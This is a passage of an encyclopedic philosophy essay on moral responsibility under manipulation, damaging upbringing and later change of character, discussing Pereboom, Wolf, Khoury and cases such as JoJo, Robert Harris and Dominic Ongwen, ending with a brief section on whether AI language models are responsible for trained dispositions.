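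This is why Mele requires a sudden, radical change of values that the person can't undo. With that restriction, a bypassing view can excuse Sally without excusing Plum in Case 4, who had ordinary chances to assess his values. It is less useful for Case 1, since the button only strengthens a selfishness Plum already had. And it doesn't excuse agents whose makers fixed their values from the start, since those agents had no earlier capacities to bypass.

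### Accepting that Plum is responsible

McKenna thinks that soft-line replies are risky for compatibilists because someone could in principle artificially reproduce whatever causes ordinary action. Once a compatibilist has named the feature that Plum lacks, Pereboom can write a new case in which the neuroscientists supply it, as the history of Case 1 shows to some extent. Compatibilists will then have to say that a manipulated person who has everything they require is responsible, and McKenna advises them to prepare to say so.

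The hard-line reply starts from Case 4 and works back to Case 1. In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary man who kills for selfish reasons after thinking it over. A compatibilist sees no reason to excuse him just because causes determined his decision. If the four cases don't differ in any relevant way, Plum is also responsible in Cases 3, 2 and even 1. Pereboom needs readers to be more confident that Plum has an excuse in Case 1 than that he lacks one in Case 4, while McKenna needs them at least to doubt that Plum has an excuse in Case 1.

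Sofia Jeppsson defends another version of the hard-line reply. She suggests that when we identify with someone like Plum, we think about his options and reasons rather than about what the neuroscientists are doing, and he then seems free. She thinks we ought to take this perspective when we deal with other people. Moore objects to relying on the agent's own perspective in deterministic and manipulated cases, and argues that both McKenna's reply and Jeppsson's fail. The worry about perspective is reasonable. On the morning of the killing, Sally sees herself as having options and reasons, and she has no idea what happened to her during the night. Someone who considers only her perspective will therefore miss the fact that makes others want to excuse her.

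Pereboom says he can't call a compatibilist irrational for rejecting his argument if her intuitions about the cases differ from his. He thinks the argument is most likely to influence people who are new to the debate and haven't yet taken a side. It therefore matters how such people judge manipulated agents and why.

### Experiments on manipulation

In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2012), Chandra Sripada studied why people judge manipulated agents unfree. He asked people whether a manipulated agent was free and what the manipulation had done to him, then used statistical methods to find which of their other beliefs explained their verdicts. Those who judged the agent unfree tended to do so because they thought the manipulation had damaged his psychological capacities, not because they thought he lacked ultimate control over what he did.

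Sripada's result mainly casts doubt on the premise that the cases don't differ in any relevant way. If people excuse a manipulated agent because they think he is impaired, that gives them no reason to excuse an unimpaired person in Case 4. The result also casts some doubt on the premise that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, because readers may not fully believe Pereboom's stipulation that Plum's capacities are unimpaired.

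In five studies reported in *Manipulating Morality* (2015), Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw had participants read about people who did something immoral in circumstances that someone else had arranged. Participants blamed the wrongdoer less when the other person had intended that very act, but the effect disappeared when the act didn't closely match the intention. Phillips and Shaw traced the effect to the impression that the other person was controlling the wrongdoer. This too bears on the premise that the cases are alike, because someone other than the murderer intends the murder in Cases 1 and 2 but not in Case 4. People may therefore judge the cases differently for a reason that has nothing to do with determinism.

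In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (2017), Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo ran seven experiments to try to separate the features of manipulation. People held manipulated agents less responsible, especially when the manipulation bypassed the agent's own mental states. This is a reason for caution about the first premise. Plum's own reasoning leads to the killing in Case 1, so he shouldn't have the excuse that the soldiers in *The Manchurian Candidate* have, but readers who imagine neuroscientists pressing a button may excuse him anyway.

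The experiments can explain why people excuse manipulated agents without showing that they are right to. Arpaly has challenged anyone who excuses Beth to explain why an evil person's influence should excuse her if a similar influence from a chance natural event would not. If people blame Natalie more than Sally, for example, it isn't obvious that they should, since both women lost their values overnight and neither could have prevented it. The same doubt arises in Boyd's more familiar case. Judging by Phillips and Shaw's findings, people would probably blame him less if they learned that his instructors had wanted recruits to humiliate travellers than if the instructors had only wanted faster searches, even if the training and its effect on him had been the same.

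## Whether a damaging upbringing excuses

Cole's parents taught him his values over many years. If that excuses him, it also excuses many other people who learned their cruelty at home. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) proposed that a bad upbringing excuses only people whom it has left unable to see what is wrong with the way they act.

### The dictator's son

Wolf's example is JoJo, the favourite son of Jo the First, an evil and sadistic dictator. JoJo spends much of his childhood at his father's side, takes him as a role model and comes to share his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture chambers or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers with an emphatic yes.

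JoJo meets Frankfurt's conditions for responsibility, since he acts on the desires he wants to act on. Wolf still thinks it "dubious at best" that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. If he were excused because he didn't create his own values, everyone would be excused.

Wolf bases a different explanation on the criminal law. Under the M'Naghten rule, the traditional English test of insanity, a sane defendant knows what he is doing and whether it is right or wrong. Wolf's moral version has three conditions: a person's desires must govern her acts, her deepest values must govern her desires, and she must be able to tell right from wrong. JoJo meets the first two conditions but cannot tell right from wrong.

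JoJo can plan, argue and run a country, so "insane" is an odd word for him. He lacks moral competence, which Wolf describes in *Freedom Within Reason* as the ability to do the right thing for the right reason. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”*, explains that on Wolf's account a person has this ability only if she has the necessary capacities and nothing prevents her from using them. Rose, a professor who watches television when she should be grading papers, meets both requirements and is to blame. Tony, whose upbringing resembles JoJo's, is psychologically unable to do what is right, so Wolf doesn't hold him fully responsible.

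Childhood has a smaller role in Wolf's view than in historical views, because it matters only through its effects. JoJo would have the same excuse if a fever had left him unable to see that torture is wrong, and no excuse if he had come through his childhood able to see it. The fact that a person couldn't help acquiring her values also doesn't excuse her, since most decent people couldn't help acquiring theirs. Wolf thinks a person deserves blame only if she could have done otherwise, but a swimmer who rescues a drowning child can deserve praise even if she could not have chosen otherwise.

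By the definitions used here, Wolf holds a present-state view, because her conditions concern what people are like when they act. But she requires more for responsibility than Adams or Smith does. Adams would presumably blame JoJo for his contempt, because JoJo has seen his victims suffer and knows they are human beings. Wolf would first ask whether JoJo was able to learn anything from what he saw.

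Since Ames, Boyd and Cole are now alike, Wolf's view gives the same verdict on all three. If they can still see why a stranger's humiliation matters, Cole's childhood doesn't excuse him. If they can't, Ames has the same excuse as Cole, even though she deliberately made herself unable to see this. Anyone who finds that unacceptable would have to combine Wolf's view with tracing.

### How much people blame JoJo

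Wolf presents it as common sense that JoJo isn't responsible. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, report that their students needed a good deal of coaching before they agreed. Faraci and Shoemaker therefore ran an experiment at Bowling Green State University, with 30 students reading each of three stories. The first was about a cruel dictator and didn't mention his upbringing. The second was close to Wolf's story but added that the country had no contact with the outside world. In the third, JoJo also spends a year in a developed country at 21 and learns that leaders there treat their subjects with respect, but he goes home and behaves like his father. The students rated how blameworthy the dictator was from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

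In *Huck vs. JoJo*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2014) then tested a less exotic character, a white man called Tom who sees that a black man has fallen in the street. One Tom grew up in New Orleans, learned to respect everyone equally, but chose as an adult to become a racist. The other grew up on an isolated island in the Louisiana bayous, where people taught him that he had a duty to humiliate non-white people. In some versions Tom spits on the man. In others he helps the man up, against his own racist beliefs, and participants rated how praiseworthy he was. Between 83 and 85 people read each version.

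| Character | What he does | Mean rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator, upbringing not mentioned | Imprisons, tortures and kills on a whim | 5.8 (blame) |
| JoJo, raised in isolation | The same | 4.77 (blame) |
| JoJo, after a year abroad | The same | 4.93 (blame) |
| Tom, raised to respect everyone | Spits on the man | 6.68 (blame) |
| Tom, raised as a racist | Spits on the man | 5.4 (blame) |
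| Tom, raised to respect everyone | Helps the man up | 4.28 (praise) |
| Tom, raised as a racist | Helps the man up | 5.40 (praise) |

A bad upbringing lowered blame by about a point in both experiments but left it well above zero. None of the students who read about the isolated JoJo thought he was entirely blameless. This undermines Wolf's claim that people ordinarily excuse him. It leaves open whether moral blindness excuses, because the stories never say that JoJo is unable to see that torture is wrong, and many readers may have assumed that he could.

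Faraci and Shoemaker had expected JoJo's year abroad to make him more blameworthy, since he could no longer plead ignorance. It made no significant difference. A defender of Wolf could say that JoJo was incapable of learning from what he saw. Faraci and Shoemaker prefer to say that learning from it was possible but hard. JoJo doesn't know that treating people with ill will is wrong at all, which is a broader ignorance than not knowing a particular moral rule, and meeting a few kinder rulers might not change his mind. However, with only 30 students per story, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

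Difficulty would also explain the ratings for praise. If it is harder for someone with a racist upbringing to do the right thing, he deserves less blame when he fails and more praise when he succeeds. But not every kind of difficulty excuses. In its discussion of addiction, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that getting up early for work and changing a messy nappy are hard too, and nobody thinks this excuses people who don't do them. It also describes another kind of difficulty, that of being bad at recognising and correcting one's own distorted impressions. JoJo's difficulty is of this kind, because it never strikes him that he should try to be kind.

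In a later experiment, reported in *Good Selves, True Selves*, Faraci and Shoemaker gave the stories about Tom to 307 people online and also asked whether what he did expressed "the person he really is deep down inside". People thought that spitting on the man expressed Tom's true self less if he had grown up among racists, and this difference statistically accounted for the pattern in their ratings of praise and blame. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people give someone the benefit of the doubt when his surroundings readily explain his bad behaviour. If so, people may blame JoJo less because they imagine a better man underneath, although Wolf's story rules this out by making cruelty part of JoJo's deepest ideal.

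### Robert Harris

In the early summer of 1978, Robert Harris and his brother kidnapped two teenagers, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, near San Diego to get a car for a bank robbery. Harris promised not to hurt them. He told them to wait, report the car stolen and give a false description of the thieves. Then he shot them dead. Afterwards he laughed about it and ate a hamburger the teenagers had bought for lunch.

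Agule's *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers* also describes Harris's childhood. His father attacked his mother while she was pregnant, and Harris was born months early. His father beat him with a bamboo cane, and sometimes loaded a gun and told him to run. His mother came to resent him and abandoned him when he was 14. He had a learning disability and a speech problem, and his family could not afford treatment. He spent most of his early teens in custody, where he was raped several times and twice tried to kill himself.

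Watson made the case famous among philosophers in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987). He was examining P. F. Strawson's remark that being "unfortunate in formative circumstances" can lead us to stop resenting someone. Harris's childhood didn't have this effect on Watson, who felt both sympathy for the boy and outrage at the man. It also troubled him that he might have become just as vile if he had grown up as Harris did. That thought makes it harder to condemn Harris from a position of superiority, but it doesn't make the murders any less cruel or show that Harris couldn't understand what he was doing.

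One reason to excuse people like Harris is that blame makes a moral demand, and there seems little point in making demands of someone who can't understand them. But Robert H. Wallace notes that Watson saw a disturbing consequence, that extreme evil would exempt people from responsibility. *Moral responsibility and evil* describes this as a paradox in which the worse the crime, the more we want to blame the criminal and the more we doubt that he was sane. Wolf can avoid part of the paradox by insisting that a terrible crime doesn't by itself show that the criminal couldn't see it was wrong, since people may understand a moral demand and reject it.

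Harris seems to have understood, at least in part, that his acts were wrong. Agule thinks his taunts and his efforts to avoid capture show he was aware that other people would see what he did as deeply wrong. For Wolf, that isn't quite enough, since someone could know that people condemn murder without being able to see why they should. The medical evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Doctors' diagnoses included antisocial personality disorder, fetal alcohol syndrome, post-traumatic stress disorder and brain damage, but at the trial Harris's lawyers tried to blame his brother for the worst of the crimes and did not argue that Harris was mentally incompetent.

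Agule argues that the main theories of responsibility can't explain the ambivalence people feel about Harris. A present-state theorist can point to the damage that Harris's childhood did to his adult capacities, Fischer and Ravizza to his lack of an ordinary moral education, and Pereboom to causes beyond his control. Each theory may be difficult to apply, but it should eventually give a definite answer about how responsible Harris was, which would leave nothing to be ambivalent about.

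Agule explains our lasting discomfort about Harris by arguing that blame and sympathy can both be fitting responses to the same person, even though they pull us in different directions. When Governor Pete Wilson refused to spare Harris from execution, he spoke of his great compassion for "Robert Harris the child". On Agule's account, Wilson could consistently feel that compassion and hold the adult fully to blame. This explanation of the discomfort seems right, and it shows that our sympathy for Harris is poor evidence that he was less to blame. But Agule assumes from the start that some people with terrible histories are responsible for what they do, so his argument doesn't establish that Harris was one of them. Watson's later distinction between attributability and accountability offers another explanation, on which the murders reveal Harris's character even if it isn't fair to hold him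 fully accountable for them.

### Slave owners

Wolf extended her argument from JoJo to whole societies. She suggested that the slave owners of the 1850s, the Nazis of the 1930s and many male chauvinists of her father's generation were less than fully responsible, because their societies strongly encouraged them to act as they did. Michael Slote had already made a similar argument about ancient Greece in *Is Virtue Possible?* (1982). He thought that Greek slave owners were unable to see what virtue required of them regarding slavery because of the limits of their culture, and not just their personal failings.

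In *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994), Moody-Adams argued that nobody has shown that a culture can make people unable to see that its practices are wrong. A culture's practices last only because people keep them going, and those people can question them. She thinks much of what looks like cultural blindness is affected ignorance, which means choosing not to know what one can and should know. For example, a factory owner who tells his foreman to get results and spare him the details is choosing not to know how the foreman treats the workers.

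Aristotle's *Politics* provides some evidence for her view. It replies to people who thought slavery was contrary to nature, so an educated Athenian could have come across the objection. Greeks also dreaded becoming slaves themselves if their city lost a war. But someone can dread being enslaved and still believe, as Aristotle did, that other people are naturally suited to slavery.

Levy, who defends the excuse, points out that people depend on others for most of what they know. Someone who grows up among respected people who all treat slavery as normal has some reason to think it is normal, and a lone critic will probably strike him as a crank. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), Levy argues more generally that people often arrive at false beliefs by responding reasonably to a bad epistemic environment, in which the usual signs of a trustworthy source are misleading. If this happened to Greek slave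 owners, they didn't choose to be ignorant, and it is hard to say what they should have done differently.

Relying on one's neighbours' beliefs is less reasonable when there is strong evidence against those beliefs in one's own house. Slave owners saw slaves run away, resist, and grieve when their children were sold. Owners also profited from believing that none of this mattered, which gave them a motive not to think about it. Levy could answer that they interpreted what they saw in light of what everyone around them believed. That answer is more convincing for Athens than for the American South in the 1850s, where slave owners knew that abolitionists condemned slavery and that Britain had ended it in most of its colonies. So Slote's example supports a cultural excuse better than Wolf's does.

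### Telling blindness from refusal

A description of someone's childhood or culture rarely shows whether he was unable to see that he was doing wrong. How he reacts when other people wrong him is better evidence. If Cole thinks it unfair, and not merely unpleasant, when a supervisor humiliates him in front of a queue, he already has the concept he needs to see what is wrong with humiliating a traveller. He would only have to apply it to strangers. Someone with no concept of unfairness would have a much stronger claim that he couldn't see he was doing wrong.

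Whether a damaging upbringing excuses someone also depends on how he responded to people who saw things differently. If he listened and still couldn't see their point, he may have been unable to see it. If he changed the subject, used euphemisms or punished people for raising it, he probably suspected they had a point. FitzPatrick made a similar argument about Potter's dismissal of George Bailey.

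It also matters how old the person was when the damage began, and whether anyone had treated him decently before then. A child who spent several years in an ordinary family has probably learned what kindness is, even if he later had to suppress it to survive. A further consideration is what he would have risked by acting on any doubts. JoJo would have risked his father's favour, but a child soldier might have risked his life. Such a risk can excuse someone for obeying even if he knew he was doing wrong, which is a different excuse from moral blindness.

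### Dominic Ongwen

The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group led by Joseph Kony, abducted Dominic Ongwen when he was nine and conscripted him to fight. He grew up in the group and rose to command one of its brigades. On 4 February 2021, the International Criminal Court convicted him of 61 war crimes and crimes against humanity that he committed in his twenties. They included attacks on four camps for displaced people, sexual crimes against women and girls, and conscripting children under 15 to fight.

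Ongwen's lawyers argued that he had a mental illness and had acted under duress. Either would have been a complete defence, but the judges rejected both. They held that having been the victim of a crime doesn't in itself justify committing similar ones. His abduction could therefore affect the verdict only if it had left him mentally incapable, or under threat, when he committed the crimes years later.

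This resembles a present-state view, and it is close to Wolf's because the verdict depends partly on what Ongwen could understand. But the legal test is narrower than hers. Under the court's statute, a defendant is not responsible if a mental disease or defect has destroyed his capacity to appreciate the nature or unlawfulness of his conduct, or to control it. Wolf would excuse JoJo because he fails to see why torture is wrong, but the court would convict him because he has no illness and presumably knows what the law forbids.

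The judges gave Ongwen's childhood more weight when they sentenced him. The ICC's *Sentence* (2021) sets out what each side asked for:

- The prosecution said that his abduction and his years in the LRA as a child warranted a reduction of about a third, and asked for at least 20 years but less than 30.
- The defence asked for his release on the basis of time served, or for 10 years at most, and wanted him to go through the reconciliation rituals of the Acholi people of northern Uganda.
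- Lawyers for the 4,095 victims taking part in the case saw no mitigating circumstances and asked for life imprisonment.

On 6 May 2021, the judges sentenced Ongwen to 25 years in prison. Human Rights Watch (2021) explains that they decided against a life sentence because of his personal circumstances, though other aspects of the case would have made one appropriate. One of the three judges wanted 30 years. The ICC's *Dominic Ongwen sentenced to 25 years of imprisonment* states that the judges gave "certain weight in mitigation" to his childhood, his abduction and his early stay with the LRA. But they again rejected his claims of duress and substantially diminished mental capacity, this time as reasons for a shorter sentence. They also ruled that the court's statute gave them no power to replace prison with Acholi rituals. In December 2022, the ICC's Appeals Chamber confirmed the sentence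 by a majority, with Judge Ibáñez Carranza partly dissenting.

Wolf's view can't explain Ongwen's shorter sentence. The judges did not think his childhood had substantially diminished his capacities, so on her view it should not have reduced his responsibility. A historical view could explain the shorter sentence, because on such a view a man whose captors raised him from the age of nine may be less to blame than an equally capable man who joined the LRA as an adult. Faraci and Shoemaker could say that doing right was harder for Ongwen, even though he was able to do it.

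From their own words, the judges seem to have been showing Ongwen mercy rather than treating him as less to blame. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *ICC sentences former rebel commander to 25 years in prison* (2021), they describe him as someone who "willfully and lucidly brought tremendous suffering upon his victims" but had earlier endured extreme suffering at the hands of the same group. According to AfricanLII (2021), they also insisted that his background "by no means" overshadowed his culpable conduct. This fits Adams's description of the officer from the Hitler Youth, who is to blame but has a special claim to mercy, and Agule's view that blame and sympathy can both be appropriate. If the judges were showing mercy, the victims' lawyers could agree with everything they said about Ongwen's guilt and object only to the length of the sentence.

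## Whether responsibility lasts when character changes

In 2021, judges sentenced Ongwen for what he had done in his twenties. People often face blame long after the act, and by then some have changed. At seventy, Ames is gentle with everyone and ashamed of how she used to treat travellers. Is she still to blame for tipping out a suitcase thirty years ago?

This section asks how responsible Ames is at a later time, which Khoury calls "diachronic responsibility". Nothing that has happened since can change how responsible she was at the desk. In *Synchronic and diachronic responsibility*, Khoury observes that most theorists think diachronic responsibility depends simply on personal identity, so Ames remains just as blameworthy as long as she is the same person. He thinks it depends instead on psychological connectedness.

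### Being the same person

Two mental states at different times are directly connected when the earlier one caused the later one and the two are alike. For example, a memory is connected to the original experience, and a value someone holds now is connected to the same value they held ten years ago. Connectedness comes in degrees, because more or fewer of these links can hold between two times, whereas identity is all or nothing.

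In *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, Khoury and Matheson argue that being the same person can't be enough to keep someone blameworthy. On the leading psychological theory, you are the same person as your two-year-old self because a chain of close day-to-day psychological connections runs between you. Such a chain can link two stages of a life that share no memories or values. On the leading biological theory, you remain the same person as long as the same organism stays alive.

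Khoury and Matheson give the example of Leon, who at thirty is a ruthless conquistador. He massacres the people of an island where the water lets anyone who drinks it live beyond 500. His character changes no faster than other people's, but by 530 he is a moral saint who has none of his old attitudes and doesn't remember the massacre. Both theories count him as the same person. Khoury and Matheson think it absurd to call him blameworthy at that point, because blame attributes a flaw to someone and he no longer has it.

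It will always be true that Leon was blameworthy at thirty, but that doesn't mean he is still blameworthy, just as a swimmer who was fast at twenty may be slow now.

### Ames at fifty, sixty and seventy

Suppose that three attitudes lay behind what Ames did at forty. She was quick to suspect people, a stranger's embarrassment left her unmoved, and she was content to be like that. They fade one at a time:

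- At fifty, she is as suspicious and unmoved as ever, but something her niece said has made her uneasy about it.
- At sixty, other people's embarrassment pains her, though she still suspects strangers too quickly.
- At seventy, she has none of the three attitudes.

On Khoury's view, she is somewhat less to blame for that morning at fifty than she was at forty, still less at sixty, and not at all at seventy. Khoury and Matheson don't say exactly how blame decreases as the connections weaken. It might hold steady for years and then drop after a moral epiphany. Walter Glannon thinks a person remains fully responsible as long as enough connectedness is left. Khoury objects that one more tiny change could then take a person from fully responsible to not responsible at all.

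Only the attitudes that produced the act count, so it would make no difference if Ames had also lost interest in politics. In Khoury's view, blame can also grow. He imagines Jane, who insults her brother and half regrets it. If she later stops regretting it and wishes she had been crueller, he thinks she becomes more to blame for the original insult.

This may seem to make it too easy to escape blame. Brandon Warmke and Michael McKenna write that the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik would have remained blameworthy even if he had repented immediately. Khoury's *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness* (2022) answers this kind of worry by arguing that values are tied to so many other beliefs, feelings and habits that nobody sheds them overnight without becoming a very different person. That is a good answer about Ames, whose hardness took years to form, but it shows only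 that immediate reform is rare. If Breivik really had changed that deeply in an afternoon, Khoury would have to say that he was no longer to blame, and many people would find that hard to accept.

### Apology, forgiveness and punishment

People who apologise sincerely often disown the attitudes they acted from. If Ames apologises at sixty, she tells the traveller something true about how she has changed. On Khoury's view, this is why an apology can make forgiveness appropriate.

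Forgiveness has puzzled philosophers because it seems to make sense only for people who are to blame, yet those people deserve blame. Khoury replies that it makes sense for people who *were* to blame and may now be less so. To repent is to break down the attitudes behind the act, which removes some or all of the grounds for blame. At sixty, Ames might deserve partial forgiveness. Khoury draws two conclusions that many people will resist. The first is that nothing is unforgivable in principle, since any offender could in principle change completely. The second is that victims aren't always free to withhold forgiveness. If the traveller knows how thoroughly Ames has changed by seventy and still resents her, he is mistaken about what she is like.

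Khoury illustrates the problem of punishment with Red, the ageing prisoner in the film *The Shawshank Redemption*, who committed a murder as a teenager. Forty years later, Red tells the parole board that he wishes he could talk sense to the "stupid kid" who did it, but that the kid is long gone. Fitting the sentence to the crime leaves out what Red has become, while aiming only at rehabilitation leaves out what he deserves. Khoury suggests that punishment should depend on desert, and desert on what the offender is like now. Red would then deserve no further punishment, but a murderer who had truly reformed before his trial would deserve none at all, and Khoury admits that the proposal needs more work.

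### Sally before, during and after

Khoury also uses the distinction to defend present-state views against manipulation cases. He discusses an earlier version of Mele's story about Sally, the gentle woman who wakes up with a killer's values. In one variant, the psychologists restore her old values straight after the killing. Khoury says we should then ask separately about the woman who went to bed, the woman who killed George, and the woman whose values have come back. Everyone agrees that the first and third are not to blame, and philosophers disagree only about the second.

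Turning a harmless person into a killer takes a change so drastic that it breaks the killer's psychological connections to the person who existed before and after. We can therefore infer nothing about the killer from the woman's innocence before and after. Khoury suspects that people who excuse "Sally" are often thinking of that innocent woman.

As evidence, Khoury describes Curt, who kills his neighbour today because psychologists changed his values fifty years ago. People seem less willing to excuse Curt, and Khoury thinks this is because they can't picture an innocent man about to return. But Mele could also blame Curt, since Mele's condition covers only very recent manipulation. Mele's main version of Sally's story is a better test, because nobody restores her values in it and many people excuse her anyway. Khoury can still say that they are thinking of the gentle woman she was the night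 before. That may be part of the explanation, but people can distinguish the two women and still think the killer never had a chance to be anything else.

### Tracy's machine

A different manipulation case is a problem for both tracing and Khoury's theory. Matheson (2023), in *Self-Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, describes Tracy, a nasty but skilled neuroscientist of twenty-five. George got a job she wanted, so she decides to kill him once he has more to lose. In case she softens, she builds a machine that, in fifty years, will give her an irresistible desire to kill him if she hasn't already done so. She erases her memory of the machine and accidentally erases her memory of the grudge too. Over the next ten years she meets kind people and slowly becomes kind. She runs into George again, marries him and has children with him. When she is seventy-five, the machine switches on and she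 kills him.

Tracing implies that Tracy is responsible, because she foresaw the killing, intended it and had full control when she arranged it. Jeff the Jerk, by contrast, couldn't foresee the firings. Matheson thinks Tracy is not *fully* responsible at seventy-five, because she has become the victim of someone whose values she no longer shares. Yet she seems more responsible than Tony, an equally kind man whom others manipulate into murder. Khoury's theory can't explain the difference, since neither Tracy nor Tony has the attitudes that would make resentment fitting.

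Matheson explains it by separating resentment from duties of repair. Wrongdoers typically owe an apology, compensation and an effort to reform, and some of these duties can outlast the attitudes behind the wrong. Tracy has reformed, but she has never apologised for what she did at twenty-five. One might object that an apology expresses guilt, which on his view no longer fits her. He replies that people can have admirable reasons to express guilt that doesn't fit, as a lorry driver can after killing a pedestrian through no fault of his own.

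But if the lorry driver owes an apology, Tony presumably does too. Tracy's case must differ because her debt comes from a wrong she chose to do, not just from a death she caused. With that addition, Matheson's distinction works well for Ames. At seventy she may no longer deserve the traveller's resentment, but she should still apologise if she never has.

### Past selves as other people

In *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, Sebo asks what would follow if each moral agent lasted only a few seconds, so that a human life was a long series of agents. None of them would be directly to blame for what an earlier one did. But we already hold people responsible in various ways for what others do. People who share an intention are complicit in carrying it out. Someone with the same dispositions as a wrongdoer can be criticised for having them. And people can be liable for acts they had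 no part in, as when an American president apologises for a war that an earlier administration fought. Sebo thinks we are responsible in these ways for most of our own past acts.

He applies this to three husbands who have affairs. The first unconsciously plans the affair, lies about it afterwards and would do it again. The second is devoted at home but becomes a different man at the bar, and he hides what happened there. The third discovers this side of himself on his only trip to Las Vegas, confesses, and makes sure it never happens again. Back at home, the first husband is complicit in the affair. The second is complicit only in the cover-up, though he should have seen the affair coming. The third is complicit in neither, but he can still be criticized for whatever he shares with the man in Las Vegas, and he still has to make amends.

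These distinctions are useful, and the last resembles Matheson's duties of repair. But the husbands also differ in what they intended, what they could foresee and what they did afterwards. Someone who thinks each husband is a single agent throughout can point to these differences without having to say that an unrepentant thief isn't directly to blame for what he stole a minute ago.

### Staying blameworthy for good

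Clarke's *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?* defends the view that wrongdoers stay blameworthy forever. He argues that someone guilty of a particular theft remains guilty of it. To his ear, "I was guilty of that offence, but I am no longer guilty of it" can't be true. He adds that whoever is guilty is culpable, whoever is culpable is to blame, and whoever is to blame is worthy of blame.

In *Blameworthiness Is Terminable*, Matheson (2024) says that people who think blameworthiness is permanent confuse becoming blameworthy with remaining so. By analogy, it is fitting to fear a bear, but not once it has lost its teeth and claws. Clarke replies that blame is a response to someone for a particular act, and that later events can't change what made her blameworthy for it.

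The argument from guilt establishes less than Clarke wants. He accepts that blaming someone involves holding the act against her as well as judging that she is to blame. Even if the judgement stays true for ever, holding the act against her might stop being fitting. So he considers a thief who has confessed, repaid her victim, reformed and been reconciled with him. Someone else who knows all this might still intend to tell her what he thinks of the theft, and might refuse to treat her as before until he has. Clarke sees nothing unfitting in that. This is easy to accept if he is a close friend of hers and the theft was last month, but harder if it was forty years ago.

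His objection about forgiveness is better. If reform has already removed all the blame, a victim who stops blaming is correcting an error rather than forgiving. Khoury can say that victims rarely know how far an offender has changed until she apologises, so in practice they often forgive as they find out. But the traveller who forgives Ames seems to give up something he was entitled to keep, and Khoury can't allow for that once Ames has changed completely.

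In a dissertation on blameworthiness over time, Fazeli rejects both sides. On his view, wrongdoers stop being blameworthy when they have received the harm they deserve, and if they never receive it, they remain blameworthy after death. Ames's blameworthiness would then depend on whether she has received that harm, perhaps partly through her shame, rather than on whether she has become gentle.

### Reform, accident and the passage of time

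Offenders sometimes plead only that the offence happened long ago. Grandjean, in *Time as a Moral Defense?* (2026), notes that this idea underlies statutes of limitations, but argues that the passage of time is no defence in itself and matters only because it gives people a chance to reform, repent and repair the harm. If Boyd is as hard at seventy as he was at forty, the thirty years give him no defence. A statute of limitations would still protect him as fully as it protects Ames, so it either needs some other justification or is at best a rough guide to who has changed.

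People can also change without trying. Suppose that Ames lost her hardness at fifty through a stroke that left her moral competence intact. Khoury holds that repentance is only one way of breaking the connections that ground blame, so the stroke would reduce her blame as much as years of effort would. But Matheson holds that if neuroscientists brainwash an offender into a better character, her duty to reform lapses without being fulfilled, and her duty to apologise remains. If Ames had instead worked at becoming gentle, she would also deserve credit for the work.

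Philosophers who hold a historical view may want a larger difference. If it matters to Ames's blame at the desk that she made herself hard, it should presumably also matter afterwards that she made herself gentle. They could say that old blame fades only when the change is the person's own doing. Ames would then still be to blame for that morning if she dreaded a disciplinary hearing and paid a surgeon to make her gentle beforehand. On Khoury's view, the operation would free her from that blame. But the rule would be hard on Cole, who has never seen any reason to change and so may need an accident, or someone else's great patience, to become gentle.

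## AI systems: responsibility for trained dispositions

Cole's parents hardened him before he had values of his own, but they didn't choose the temperament he was born with or everyone he would meet. The makers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have much more say over what their systems become. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system could ever be responsible for acting on dispositions that its makers gave it.

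The AI systems people now ask about most are language models, which generate text one small piece, or token, at a time. A model's output depends on billions of numbers called weights, which start out random. An algorithm first adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. At this stage, the model can continue a cruel letter as readily as a kind one. Developers then train it on examples of the conduct they want. They often add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The finished model may tend to be polite, to refuse certain requests and to admit when it is unsure. These are standing tendencies to act, so they count as dispositions here whether or not the model feels anything.

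When psychologists gave Sally a killer's values, they erased the ones she had. A model starts as random weights, which contain no values to erase. After the first stage of training it can write in anyone's voice, but arguably it still has no values of its own. If so, later training doesn't replace earlier values, and the model is a design case, in which others fix an agent's values from the start.

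### Diana and Ernie

In Mele's best-known design case, a goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its exact state. She works out that if she assembles a zygote in a particular way inside a woman, Mary, it will grow into a man who brings the event about. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, deliberates rationally, judges that a certain act is best, and does it. He has ideal self-control, and nobody has interfered with him since Diana made the zygote.

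De Marco and Cyr compare Ernie with Bernie, who is exactly like Ernie except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Many people think that Ernie isn't responsible for what he does, or is less responsible than Bernie. The zygote argument against compatibilism combines this reaction with the premise that, for responsibility, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe. If Ernie isn't responsible, then neither is Bernie or anyone else in such a universe.

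Bypassing views can't excuse Ernie, because he had no capacities to bypass when Diana made him. People who want to excuse him usually point to Diana's role, and *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* surveys views of this kind. According to Gudmunsen's thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Mele himself thinks compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible.

In two respects, developers are more like the neuroscientists in Pereboom's second case, who programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, than like Diana. Developers often find out what a model is like only by testing it, whereas Diana knows exactly what Ernie will do. They also aim at broad tendencies rather than at one act three decades away.

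### Goals that a robot can't shed

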